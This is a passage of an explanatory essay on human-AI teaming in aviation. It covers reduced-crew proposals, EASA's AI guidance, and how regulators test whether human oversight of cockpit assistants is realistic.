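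The requirements can also conflict. Klein and colleagues pointed out that a more adaptable machine may be harder to predict, which may make operators reluctant to adapt to it. They also explained that the automation Norman wanted, which reports when it is near its limit, is hard to build because an alarm at a fixed threshold will often sound too early or too late. A human colleague judges from the situation whether a difficulty is worth mentioning, and designers still have to find a way for machines to do the same.

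This coordination takes time and attention, and a first officer who announced every thought would be no help. Klein and colleagues therefore made controlling how much time and attention coordination takes a separate requirement.

### Needing help and benefiting from it

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these ideas into a design method for robots. The method centres on interdependence, the relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in shared work. A dependency is hard if one party can't do the job without the other, and soft if that party could do it alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a reminder. Johnson and colleagues suspect that managing soft dependencies well separates great teams from good ones.

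The method starts by breaking a job into tasks. For each task, designers rate whether the person or machine doing it can do it reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all. They then rate what each of the other team members could add: nothing, speed, reliability, or help without which the task would fail. Wherever help is possible, they decide what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. They aim to provide just enough of these abilities to support the relationships they have chosen, because too much information can do as much harm as too little.

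Johnson's analysis goes further than function allocation, which only assigns tasks. If an assistant can find a diversion airport by itself, function allocation would give it that task. Johnson's analysis would also require designers to ask how the pilot could improve the result. The pilot might know, for instance, that other flights are heading for the same airport, so designers would have to ask how the pilot could add that information to the assistant's search.

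The institute where Johnson worked won the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US government competition in which 26 teams guided simulated robots through disaster tasks. The win suggests the method is workable, though other factors may have contributed to it.

### Objections to the word "team"

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack things people rely on in a teammate, including humanlike mental models and a self whose interests they could put second to the group's. A first officer could die in a crash or lose a licence after a serious mistake. An AI-based system has no life or licence to lose, so if an investigation finds that the team failed, the pilot is the only member who can be held accountable.

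Having something at stake doesn't always improve a colleague's judgement. First officers sometimes hesitate to challenge a captain because they need the captain's good opinion. Career concerns don't affect a machine's warnings, but a captain also faces no social consequences for ignoring them.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that calling a computer a teammate encourages designers to imitate people rather than exploit what computers do differently, encourages users to trust the machine too much, and blurs who is responsible. He prefers to call computers powerful tools. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes his framework as treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. For example, a camera can focus automatically while letting the photographer choose the subject and the moment.

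Shneiderman's concern about trust fits the evidence that people overestimate fluent answers, but that evidence is about writing style, and the label "teammate" may matter much less. An experiment could test the label separately by giving pilots the same assistant, called either a "tool" or a "teammate", and counting how often they check its answers.

People who study coordination can reasonably reply to both objections that they don't need to claim the machine is a colleague. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person depends on a guide dog to navigate, which creates a new need to direct where the dog goes. Researchers can analyse that relationship in detail without assuming that the dog agreed to the journey. Klein and colleagues were similarly modest, and imagined future agents taking part as a young child or a novice can.

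IFATCA divides responsibility for failures only among people, but it wants designers, technology and controllers considered as one system. It also asks for "technology that makes us smarter – not smarter technology", which is similar to Shneiderman's preference for tools.

The four requirements are a useful checklist whatever the machine is called. The word "team" does more harm in an operations manual or a sales brochure, where readers may take it to mean that the machine will alert them when something is wrong.

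### A growing field with few pilots in it

Several groups expect human-AI teaming to become a major area of research. In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by Endsley, published a research agenda on the subject for the US Air Force. It covered situation awareness, trust, bias, training and how to measure team performance. EASA has added human factors guidance specifically for AI because it considers that AI creates needs existing guidance does not cover. Gao and colleagues argue that theories about people using passive tools don't suit systems that make their own decisions, and they have promoted human-AI interaction as a separate field in China since 2021. *Training Challenges in Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes such teaming as an emerging "defining paradigm" for flight operations.

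These are mostly predictions by people in the field, although EASA also has a practical reason for making them, since it has to judge manufacturers' applications. Publication counts give the predictions some independent support. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched three databases for papers published before April 2025 and found 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams in 53 papers. Most had appeared in the last two years.

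| Domain | Studies |
|---|---|
| Games | 10 |
| Classifying images, text or other items | 8 |
| Aviation, military and space | 7 |
| Puzzles | 6 |
| Education | 6 |
| Disaster response | 5 |
| Security and cybersecurity | 5 |
| Other | 7 |

Only one of the seven studies in the aviation group concerned an airliner cockpit. It teamed two people with an AI that suggested alternate airports in an emergency. The other six involved drones, spacecraft or military missions, and no study dealt with air traffic control. The review doesn't record participants' occupations, but so few of the settings were relevant that working pilots and controllers could have played only a very small part in the studies.

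This is partly because Hughes and Habli included only papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords. They therefore missed work on "human-autonomy teaming" and the diversion experiment with 32 airline pilots. Part of the growth they found reflects increased use of the phrase.

Hughes and Habli also sorted the studies using a classification that psychologists had developed for human teams. In the largest group, 18 studies, an AI gave a recommendation and a person made the final decision. They find it hard to say how the AI in these studies is more than a tool. In another seven, the people and the AI did the same job, which does not meet definitions of teaming that require each to contribute something unique. A strict definition would exclude both groups, which make up 25 of the 54 studies.

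Their classification shows that few of the studies looked at teams like a cockpit crew. A captain and first officer work back and forth, either can fly the aircraft, and one of them is in charge. Only two of the 54 studies combined those three features. One was about maintaining a simulated spaceship, and the other about writing quiz questions. In several of the football-with-cars studies, the person and the AI shared the lead, so the findings about leadership may not apply to a crew with a captain. Hughes and Habli also warn that results may not transfer between types of team. One of them classified all the studies, and other readers might classify some differently, but not enough to change the finding that cockpit-like teams are rare.

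### What the second pilot is for

Proposals for smaller airline crews are a practical test of the idea of an AI teammate. The British magazine FLYER notes that an Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots kept their hands just off the controls. But handling the controls is only part of a second pilot's job, and the autopilot already does most of that handling on most flights.

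The second pilot also checks the first by confirming altitudes and routes before the automation acts on them, calling out deviations, and questioning decisions. These checks sometimes fail, as with the monitoring pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts. Software can already catch some errors, such as a selected altitude that differs from the clearance, more reliably than a person.

A made-up example shows why it matters which errors a second pilot and software can each catch. Suppose a pilot makes 100 errors, 80 of them data-entry slips and 20 poor judgements. A second pilot catches 75 per cent of both kinds. Software catches 99 per cent of the slips but none of the poor judgements, and the two checks are independent.

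| Who checks | Slips left | Poor judgements left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Second pilot | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Software | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
| Both | 0.2 | 5 | 5.2 |

Replacing the second pilot with software reduces the total slightly but leaves four times as many poor judgements. The last row supports the pilots' unions' strongest argument, which is that software good enough to make single-pilot flying worth considering would make two pilots even safer.

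Sharing the workload matters most in an emergency. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 on which an engine burst after take-off from Singapore in 2010. Debris damaged many systems, and the crew spent more than 90 minutes dealing with a large number of alerts, some of which called for actions they had already taken. They eventually stopped working through the list of faults and identified what still functioned, which gave them a plan for landing. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, including two there to carry out checks.

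An AI-based system that ranked the alerts by priority might have helped that crew a great deal. But the crew changed their approach because they judged that the aircraft's instructions no longer served their purpose, and it is hard to be confident that a system trained on ordinary failures would make the same judgement.

Having two pilots does not guarantee good workload management, either. On American Airlines flight 1400 in 2007, an engine caught fire as the aircraft climbed away from St Louis. The crew interrupted the fire checklist several times, for example to tell the flight attendants that they were returning. According to Mosier and colleagues, the NTSB found that the delay in completing critical items, such as shutting off fuel to the burning engine, contributed to the failures that followed.

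The last function is taking over from a pilot who collapses. In Johnson's terms, a first officer's help is normally soft, since a captain can fly an airliner alone, but it becomes hard when the captain loses consciousness. A staffing analysis based on normal flights would not include this case.

In February 2024, the first officer of a Lufthansa flight to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the lavatory, leaving nobody in control for about ten minutes, according to Spain's accident investigators. The autopilot kept the Airbus A321 flying steadily, and the captain got back in and diverted to Madrid. Supporters of smaller crews can cite the autopilot's performance in their favor. Opponents can reply that nobody outside the cockpit knew anything was wrong until the captain tried to return, and that a problem needing a pilot could have arisen in those ten minutes.

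A lone pilot can also endanger the flight. In 2015, a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane into the Alps, killing 150 people.

### The European study

Manufacturers have proposed two kinds of smaller crew. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots take off and land together, but one flies alone in cruise while the other rests. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls, and eMCO would let airlines fly without these extra pilots. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies the whole way. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on eMCO for the A350.

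EASA commissioned a study of both from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) that included the German Aerospace Center (DLR). One of its reports, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), covers how long pilots in eMCO remain groggy after waking, as well as fatigue and boredom. These problems affect both pilots, since the one at the controls has nobody to talk to for hours and the backup may be asleep.

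European guidance on short cockpit naps recommends 20 minutes of recovery before a pilot takes control again. If the pilot at the controls fainted in eMCO, a monitoring system took two minutes to confirm it, and the resting pilot took three to wake and reach the seat, then with the recovery time 25 minutes would pass before a fully recovered pilot was flying. With two pilots in the cockpit, the gap might be seconds, although in the United Airlines simulator study that Norman cited, recognising and correcting a subtle incapacitation took up to four minutes. The automation on an eMCO aircraft would therefore have to keep it safe on its own for much longer, including during any failure in that period.

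Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compiled the risks in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* and concluded that equal safety between eMCO and normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated". IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, quoted those words to ICAO's assembly. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the risks that current cockpits could not adequately control.

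"Rules out" in that headline is too strong. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the study as using current cockpit design as its reference and limiting its conclusions to the scope of the research. The study found that nobody could show the smaller crew to be as safe, but it did not show that the smaller crew was more dangerous. The effect is nearly the same for a regulator, because the applicant has to prove that the smaller crew is as safe.

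That proof will be difficult with any cockpit, because fatal accidents are so rare. If the true rate is p per flight, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than p, one needs enough uneventful flights to bring this chance down to 0.05, which gives:

n ≈ 3 / p

To show that flights with a smaller crew have no more than one fatal accident per 5 million, an airline would need to fly about 15 million of them without one. Nobody will run that trial before approval, so manufacturers will have to argue that the smaller crew is safe one hazard at a time, using simulator tests and assumptions about how pilots respond. Such an argument can go badly wrong if the assumptions are false, as Boeing's were for the 737 MAX.

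### Manufacturers, unions and what happens next

The conclusion was a setback for manufacturers. In Aviation Week's *Daily Memo*, Thierry Dubois saw a "change of heart" at EASA. But according to AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), Airbus was likely to continue its research. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists the systems EASA would want before it reconsiders, several of which would do part of the second pilot's job. They would manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

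IFALPA opposes smaller crews altogether. It accepts that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but denies that it can make up for a missing pilot, and it doubts that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. That position goes further than the study, which limited its conclusion to current cockpits. African Pilot's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* repeats a common complaint that the proposals are commercially driven. That is probably true, and pilots' unions also have jobs to protect, but neither motive shows whether a smaller crew would be safe.

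Researchers have suggested moving some of the second pilot's work to the ground. Gao and colleagues propose a three-way arrangement of pilot, onboard system and ground station, in which all three share information and responsibility but the pilot keeps final control. Someone on the ground could help with checklists or a diversion, and wouldn't be asleep or in the same danger as the pilot. But that person would depend on a data link and might join the flight without having followed its last eight hours. Establishing common ground would then take time that the pilot does not have. If the pilot collapsed, the ground station would also need authority to control the aircraft, which creates a new security risk.

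In late 2026, airlines still fly large passenger jets with at least two pilots, as US airline rules require. EASA's guidance on AI could help a manufacturer get an onboard assistant approved. To reduce the crew to one pilot, the manufacturer would also have to show that one pilot with the assistant is as safe as two pilots are now. Pilot unions would ask why the comparison shouldn't be with two pilots who also have the assistant.

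## What regulators ask of the human role

A manufacturer seeking approval for an onboard assistant has to state what the crew will do with it. That statement becomes part of the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose an assistant proposes an unsuitable diversion airport in 1 of every 200 emergencies. If crews reject 95 per cent of these bad proposals, as the safety case assumes, they will accept an unsuitable airport in 1 of every 4,000 emergencies. If they reject only half, the rate rises to 1 in 400.

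The human role is workable if the person has the information, time, skill and authority to do what the safety case assumes. Here the crew must be able to see that a runway is too short, have time to look, know how to judge it, and be free to choose another airport. In September 2026, EASA told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested they ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Two older sets of requirements, one for aircraft and one for nuclear plants, show how a regulator can test this.

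### The rule on flight crew error

Europe adopted rule 25.1302 for large aircraft in 2007, and the United States adopted its version in 2013. Manufacturers must show that trained, qualified pilots can safely perform all the tasks associated with a piece of cockpit equipment. The rule has four main requirements:

- The cockpit must give pilots the controls and information they need for those tasks.
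- Pilots must be able to read and use them at the speed the task demands, and to see the effects of their own actions where safety depends on it.
- The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and must let the crew intervene.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

The fourth requirement stops a manufacturer from arguing that a competent pilot would never press the wrong button, though it does not cover poor hand-flying or deliberate misconduct. For example, a pilot might tap the wrong airport on the assistant's list, and the flight computer would load a route to it. The manufacturer would have to explain how the crew would notice and reverse the mistake, and could support this with a description of the design, an analysis, or evaluations with pilots in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft. Regulators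 look more closely at equipment that is new, complex or closely connected to other systems.

The third requirement would be the hardest for a learned assistant to meet, because two nearly identical emergencies could produce different proposals. The manufacturer might do better to guarantee only some of the assistant's behaviour. Conventional code could ensure that the assistant never proposes a runway below a certain length and never changes a proposal without announcing it, whatever the learned part outputs. Pilots could then predict the behaviour that matters most, even if they couldn't predict how the assistant would rank the options.

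New rules also reach the whole fleet slowly, because they normally apply only to new designs. The Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco was of a type certified in the 1990s, before 25.1302 existed. Regulators can require updates to older aircraft. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a new task to bring the crew alerting systems of large aircraft already in service as close as possible to the current standard.

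### From task analysis to the simulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines how a plant's designers decided on the human role, as well as the finished control room. Its staff use NUREG-0711, a guide last revised in 2012, which divides the human factors work into 12 elements, from planning the programme to monitoring operators once the plant is running. A relief valve that sticks open, as one did at Three Mile Island, can illustrate the main steps. The times in this example are invented.

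1. **Operating experience.** The designers look for similar events at earlier plants and find that such valves have stuck before, and that operators were misled by a light showing the command instead of the valve's position.
2. **Function allocation.** They decide that the plant will start emergency cooling automatically, and that the crew will find and isolate the leak.
3. **Task analysis.** They list what the crew must notice, decide and do. The crew need the valve's actual position, the coolant pressure and the temperature of the pipe behind the valve. They need 4 minutes to notice the problem, 6 to diagnose it and 2 to close a second valve, or 12 in all.
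4. **Important human actions.** A safety analysis shows that the crew must isolate the leak within 20 minutes, which leaves a margin of 8. Because so much depends on this action, it gets extra attention in all the later steps.
5. **Staffing, displays, procedures and training.** The designers work out how many people the task needs, put the three readings where the crew can compare them, and write and teach a procedure.
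6. **Verification.** Specialists compare the design with the task analysis, item by item. A missing valve position sensor should come to light here.
7. **Validation.** Crews work through whole scenarios in a full simulator, and the designers compare the results with criteria they set beforehand. If a crew takes 22 minutes, the designers have to find out why and decide what to change.

The time calculation would be just as useful for an AI-based system. If a diagnostic assistant cut the 6 minutes of diagnosis to 1, but operators needed 4 minutes to check its answer, the crew would gain only 1 minute. Anyone who claimed a 5-minute gain in a safety case would in effect be assuming that operators don't check the answer.

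Verification depends on the task analysis being complete. If the designers overlook a task, they won't notice that its display is missing. Validation can catch such omissions because crews have to handle the whole situation, but only if a scenario calls for the overlooked task.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

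These duties don't apply directly to aircraft. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, restated which articles apply to high-risk AI in products such as aircraft, and Article 14 isn't among them. Under Article 108 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write certain aviation rules. EASA therefore has to turn the general duty into specifications that manufacturers can meet and inspectors can check.

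### What EASA has proposed

In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, and is meant to apply first to the aviation domains named in Article 108 and possibly to others later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely.

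The draft would also restrict the systems themselves. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI-based system's function could be, and would not let a certified system keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain the system offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. This would partly address the problem of updates, because operators would know when the system's behaviour might have changed, though they would still need to learn how.

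The agency's concept papers, which are not binding, go into more detail about people. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and gave about 35 of its 283 pages to human factors. Together with later documents, it covers the main points in this way:

- **Explanation.** Explanations should help users judge whether an output is appropriate. Applicants should match the detail and timing to the task and the user's expertise, and let users ask for more. The system should also indicate how reliable its output is.
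- **Handover.** A system that shares tasks with a person should be able to propose a change in who does what, or accept one. If it fails, it should identify the failure and give the user the relevant information.
- **Over-reliance.** EASA at first treated this as a question of ethics. Slides from November 2025 by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the agency moving it to the human factors provisions.
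- **Override.** Users should be able to reject a proposal, and the system should take the rejection into account. In its list of what makes a human role workable, EASA includes alerting, override and recovery.
- **Training.** Applicants should assess whether the system could erode users' skills, and use training to reduce that risk. Waller also lists an objective for organisations to adapt their training to AI.

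Moving over-reliance out of ethics makes sense because designers can measure how often pilots accept bad advice. The provision on skills responds to a worry within the industry. EASA surveyed aviation professionals about eight imagined uses of AI and found an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7, with about two-thirds of respondents rejecting at least one. Respondents worried that human knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over tasks.

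Most of the provisions on handover and shared work are for systems that take actions. Many of them would not apply to a diversion assistant that only recommends an airport, which is at Level 1B. Yet the experiments that Onnasch's team reviewed suggest that human performance after a failure starts to drop sharply when automation begins to help choose an action. Because EASA's scale closely tracks a system's authority, it may require too little on human factors at the point where advice first affects the user's judgement.

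EASA released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, whose user may be elsewhere or not present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous summary of the proposal's opening chapters, describes two substitutes for an attentive operator. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate automatic system monitors it.

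Remote oversight depends heavily on the alert, since the remote person may have no other sign that something is wrong. If the AI doesn't detect its own mistake, it won't alert anyone. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which calls for oversight by "natural persons". EASA has some leeway because aviation rules only have to take the article into account. An independent monitor may also be safer than a bored or incapacitated human in some tasks, as automatic ground collision avoidance was for the unconscious F-16 pilot. But it would be clearer to call delegated oversight an alternative to human oversight than a form of it.

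None of these proposals has become a binding rule. The consultation on the November draft was to last three months, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work list pilot and controller licensing among the regulations concerned, so the work could eventually change what pilots and controllers must learn. In September 2026 EASA still presented both the November draft and Issue 03 as proposals, and said it would keep updating its guidance in response to comments and operating experience.

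### American guidance and Kirwan's eight areas

The FAA has tied its approach more closely to existing policy. Its framework on aircraft automation sets out guiding principles and supplies terms that match its current policies on certifying aircraft and rating pilots. Separately, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers AI in the agency's own systems. Its co-authors include Nadine Sarter, who studied mode confusion with David Woods. The guidance would apply more directly to an assistant for the FAA's controllers than to one that an airline installs in its cockpits.

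Philip Smith had already studied a tool much like a diversion assistant. In 1994 he, Charles Layton and Elaine McCoy tested 30 airline pilots on a computer aid for changing a route in flight. How the aid offered help strongly affected which options pilots explored. When the computer suggested a poor route early on, some pilots accepted it when they might otherwise have rejected it. A manufacturer would miss this effect if it tested only good recommendations.

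Kirwan's 2025 requirements are broader than EASA's human factors provisions. He groups 165 of them into eight areas: human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamworking, managing errors and failures, competence and training, and the readiness of the organisation. In his example, a storm closes both the destination and the alternate, and the crew may need to know whether the airline has a ground-handling contract at another airport. The assistant can help with that only if the airline keeps its list of contracts up to date, and improving the cockpit display would not ensure that.

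The table applies each set of requirements to the same example, an assistant that proposes a diversion airport. The nuclear guide has no legal force in aviation, so its row shows what the guide's method would add.

| Requirements | What the manufacturer would have to do | What might be missed |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1302 | Show that trained pilots can read the proposal quickly, predict how the assistant will behave, reject the airport and undo a mistaken choice | A clearly displayed proposal based on incomplete facts |
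| NUREG-0711 | Analyse the whole diversion, including facts the assistant lacks, and test crews against criteria set beforehand | A task that nobody listed |
| EASA's concept papers | Time explanations to suit the emergency, show how reliable the proposal is, and assess the loss of skill | An accurate explanation that leaves out what the AI never considered |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enable pilots to understand its limits, resist over-reliance, and disregard or stop it | How often pilots actually catch a bad proposal |
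| Kirwan | Also settle who does what, how pilots question the assistant, and who maintains the airline's data | Which of 165 requirements matter most for this product |

In the experiment with 32 pilots, most of those who had only recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover, even though they knew the limit that led to the mistake, could read the proposal easily and were free to reject it. A manufacturer could therefore make a plausible case under 25.1302 and Article 14 for an assistant that misled most of its users in that scenario. The nuclear method is most likely to expose the problem, because a full task analysis should list traffic among the things a crew must consider, and validation would measure whether the crew considered it.

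### Can the overseer oversee?

Many people who study oversight doubt that assigning someone to supervise a system makes it safer. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight gives institutions a reason to adopt flawed systems. He wanted institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

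Aviation has better-trained overseers than most government offices, but the objection still has merit. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Skitka's students still followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions after learning about this tendency, so awareness alone would not support a safety case that assumes overseers catch 95 per cent of errors. An overseer who misses an error may become the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

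EASA doesn't want the human to be a token overseer, so it asks for a realistic role with training, alerts and a means of recovery. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is also mainly a duty to design the system so that oversight can work. These requirements are sound in principle, but they will achieve little unless an inspector can refuse approval when a test shows that users accept too many bad proposals. Evaluating designs with pilots, as under 25.1302, against criteria set beforehand, as in nuclear practice, would give the inspector grounds to refuse.

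EASA suggests that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification, a formal check that the tool is reliable enough for its purpose, if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. That is reasonable if a second program recalculates every result. But the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society warns that the check is no longer independent if a person reads the tool's answer before looking for evidence about it. The exemption should depend on how well the verification catches errors, not on whether someone is assigned to do it.

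### How much a few simulator runs can show

Simulator tests can't establish how a crew will respond to every rare failure. Even for a single failure, the number of crews tested limits what a manufacturer can conclude. If n crews face the same bad proposal and all reject it, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 per cent confidence. The last column of the table shows how likely the test is to reveal a problem that 5 per cent of crews would miss.

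| Crews tested, none of whom accept the bad proposal | Miss rate that the test can't rule out | Chance that at least one crew reveals a 5% problem |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 34% |
| 24 | 12% | 71% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

The safety case for the diversion assistant assumed that crews would reject 95 per cent of bad proposals. To support that figure, the manufacturer would need to test about 59 crews and have all of them reject a bad proposal. It could test each crew only once, because they would expect a trap the second time. Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of bad proposal tested.

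Defenders of simulator testing reasonably reply that researchers can stage a rare failure instead of waiting for one. They then need to measure only how crews respond, and can estimate separately how often the AI fails. If the assistant errs in 1 of 200 emergencies, and tests with 24 crews can't rule out a miss rate of up to 12 per cent, crews would accept a bad airport in at most about 1 of 1,700 emergencies. That rate may be low enough for a tool whose errors a crew can still correct on the way to the airport.

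This works only for failures that someone thought to stage. A learned system may fail in an ordinary-looking situation that is missing from both the training data and the test scenarios. Regulators therefore add other protections. NUREG-0711 calls for reviewers to check that validation scenarios sample a wide range of conditions, including difficult ones, and for human performance to be monitored after the plant opens. EASA would require organisations to track measurable indicators in service and detect deviations, according to Halldale.

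*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* says that EASA would also let developers gather data through "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real work. If the crew don't see the system's proposals, this could reveal many of the AI's errors at little risk. It would not show how often crews catch those errors, so the manufacturer would still need the simulator. In-service monitoring could provide some of that information if airlines recorded every proposal and what the crew did about it, though pilots' associations would want to know who can see those records. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots in Europe, told Halldale that nobody should use data from pilots to punish them or for commercial gain.

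### What the guidance leaves to developers

EASA wrote its requirements at a high level so that they would apply to many technologies. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, a company that trains pilots and builds simulators, told Halldale that the draft is meant to set safety expectations, not define the technology. One requirement is that an explanation arrive at a suitable time, but developers still have to find out when that is. The pilots in the diversion experiment mostly wanted to know what the system had taken into account, while the controllers who tried CODA had no time for more explanation. Both findings came from working with users, and a developer could not have learned them from the text of the objectives.

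Worked examples could help, but few deal with the hardest questions about people. Those in Issue 02 include a system that guides landings by camera and one that suggests radio frequencies, and EASA says it has only partially applied its guidelines to them. Proxima, the example of a pilot and an AI working as a team, is "virtual", so it can't show what a real crew would find difficult. The EU's Horizon Europe research programme funded a project to develop practical methods for approving machine learning. According to EASA, the project covered how well models generalise, whether their data are complete, and how robust they are, all of which concern the model and not its user.

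The agency acknowledges that the concept papers are not definitive. It encourages early, non-binding exchanges between applicants and authorities to avoid late surprises, and wants the effort to match the risk. This approach suits a large manufacturer with its own human factors department, but a small developer would probably benefit more from a published example that follows one advisory tool from task analysis to a failed test and a redesign.

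### Should an AI have any authority?

Pilots' associations object to both the direction and the detail of the proposals. ECA told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such work. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint position paper with the international pilots' federation, calls for calibrated trust, explainable systems and training that preserves pilots' core skills. As African Pilot (2026) summarises it, people held responsible for outcomes must understand the systems they use and keep a matching degree of control over them.

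EASA responds by classifying systems according to their authority and asking for more evidence as that authority increases. There may also be time to settle the argument. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or a Level 3B system before 2050.

The associations are right that responsibility should match control, and their demand for understanding comes close to defining a workable role. A ban on all machine authority is harder to defend, because pilots must already follow a collision avoidance system's instructions over a controller's. Such a ban could also make the human role less workable. If pilots had to approve every action, their authority would be only formal when they had no time to think.
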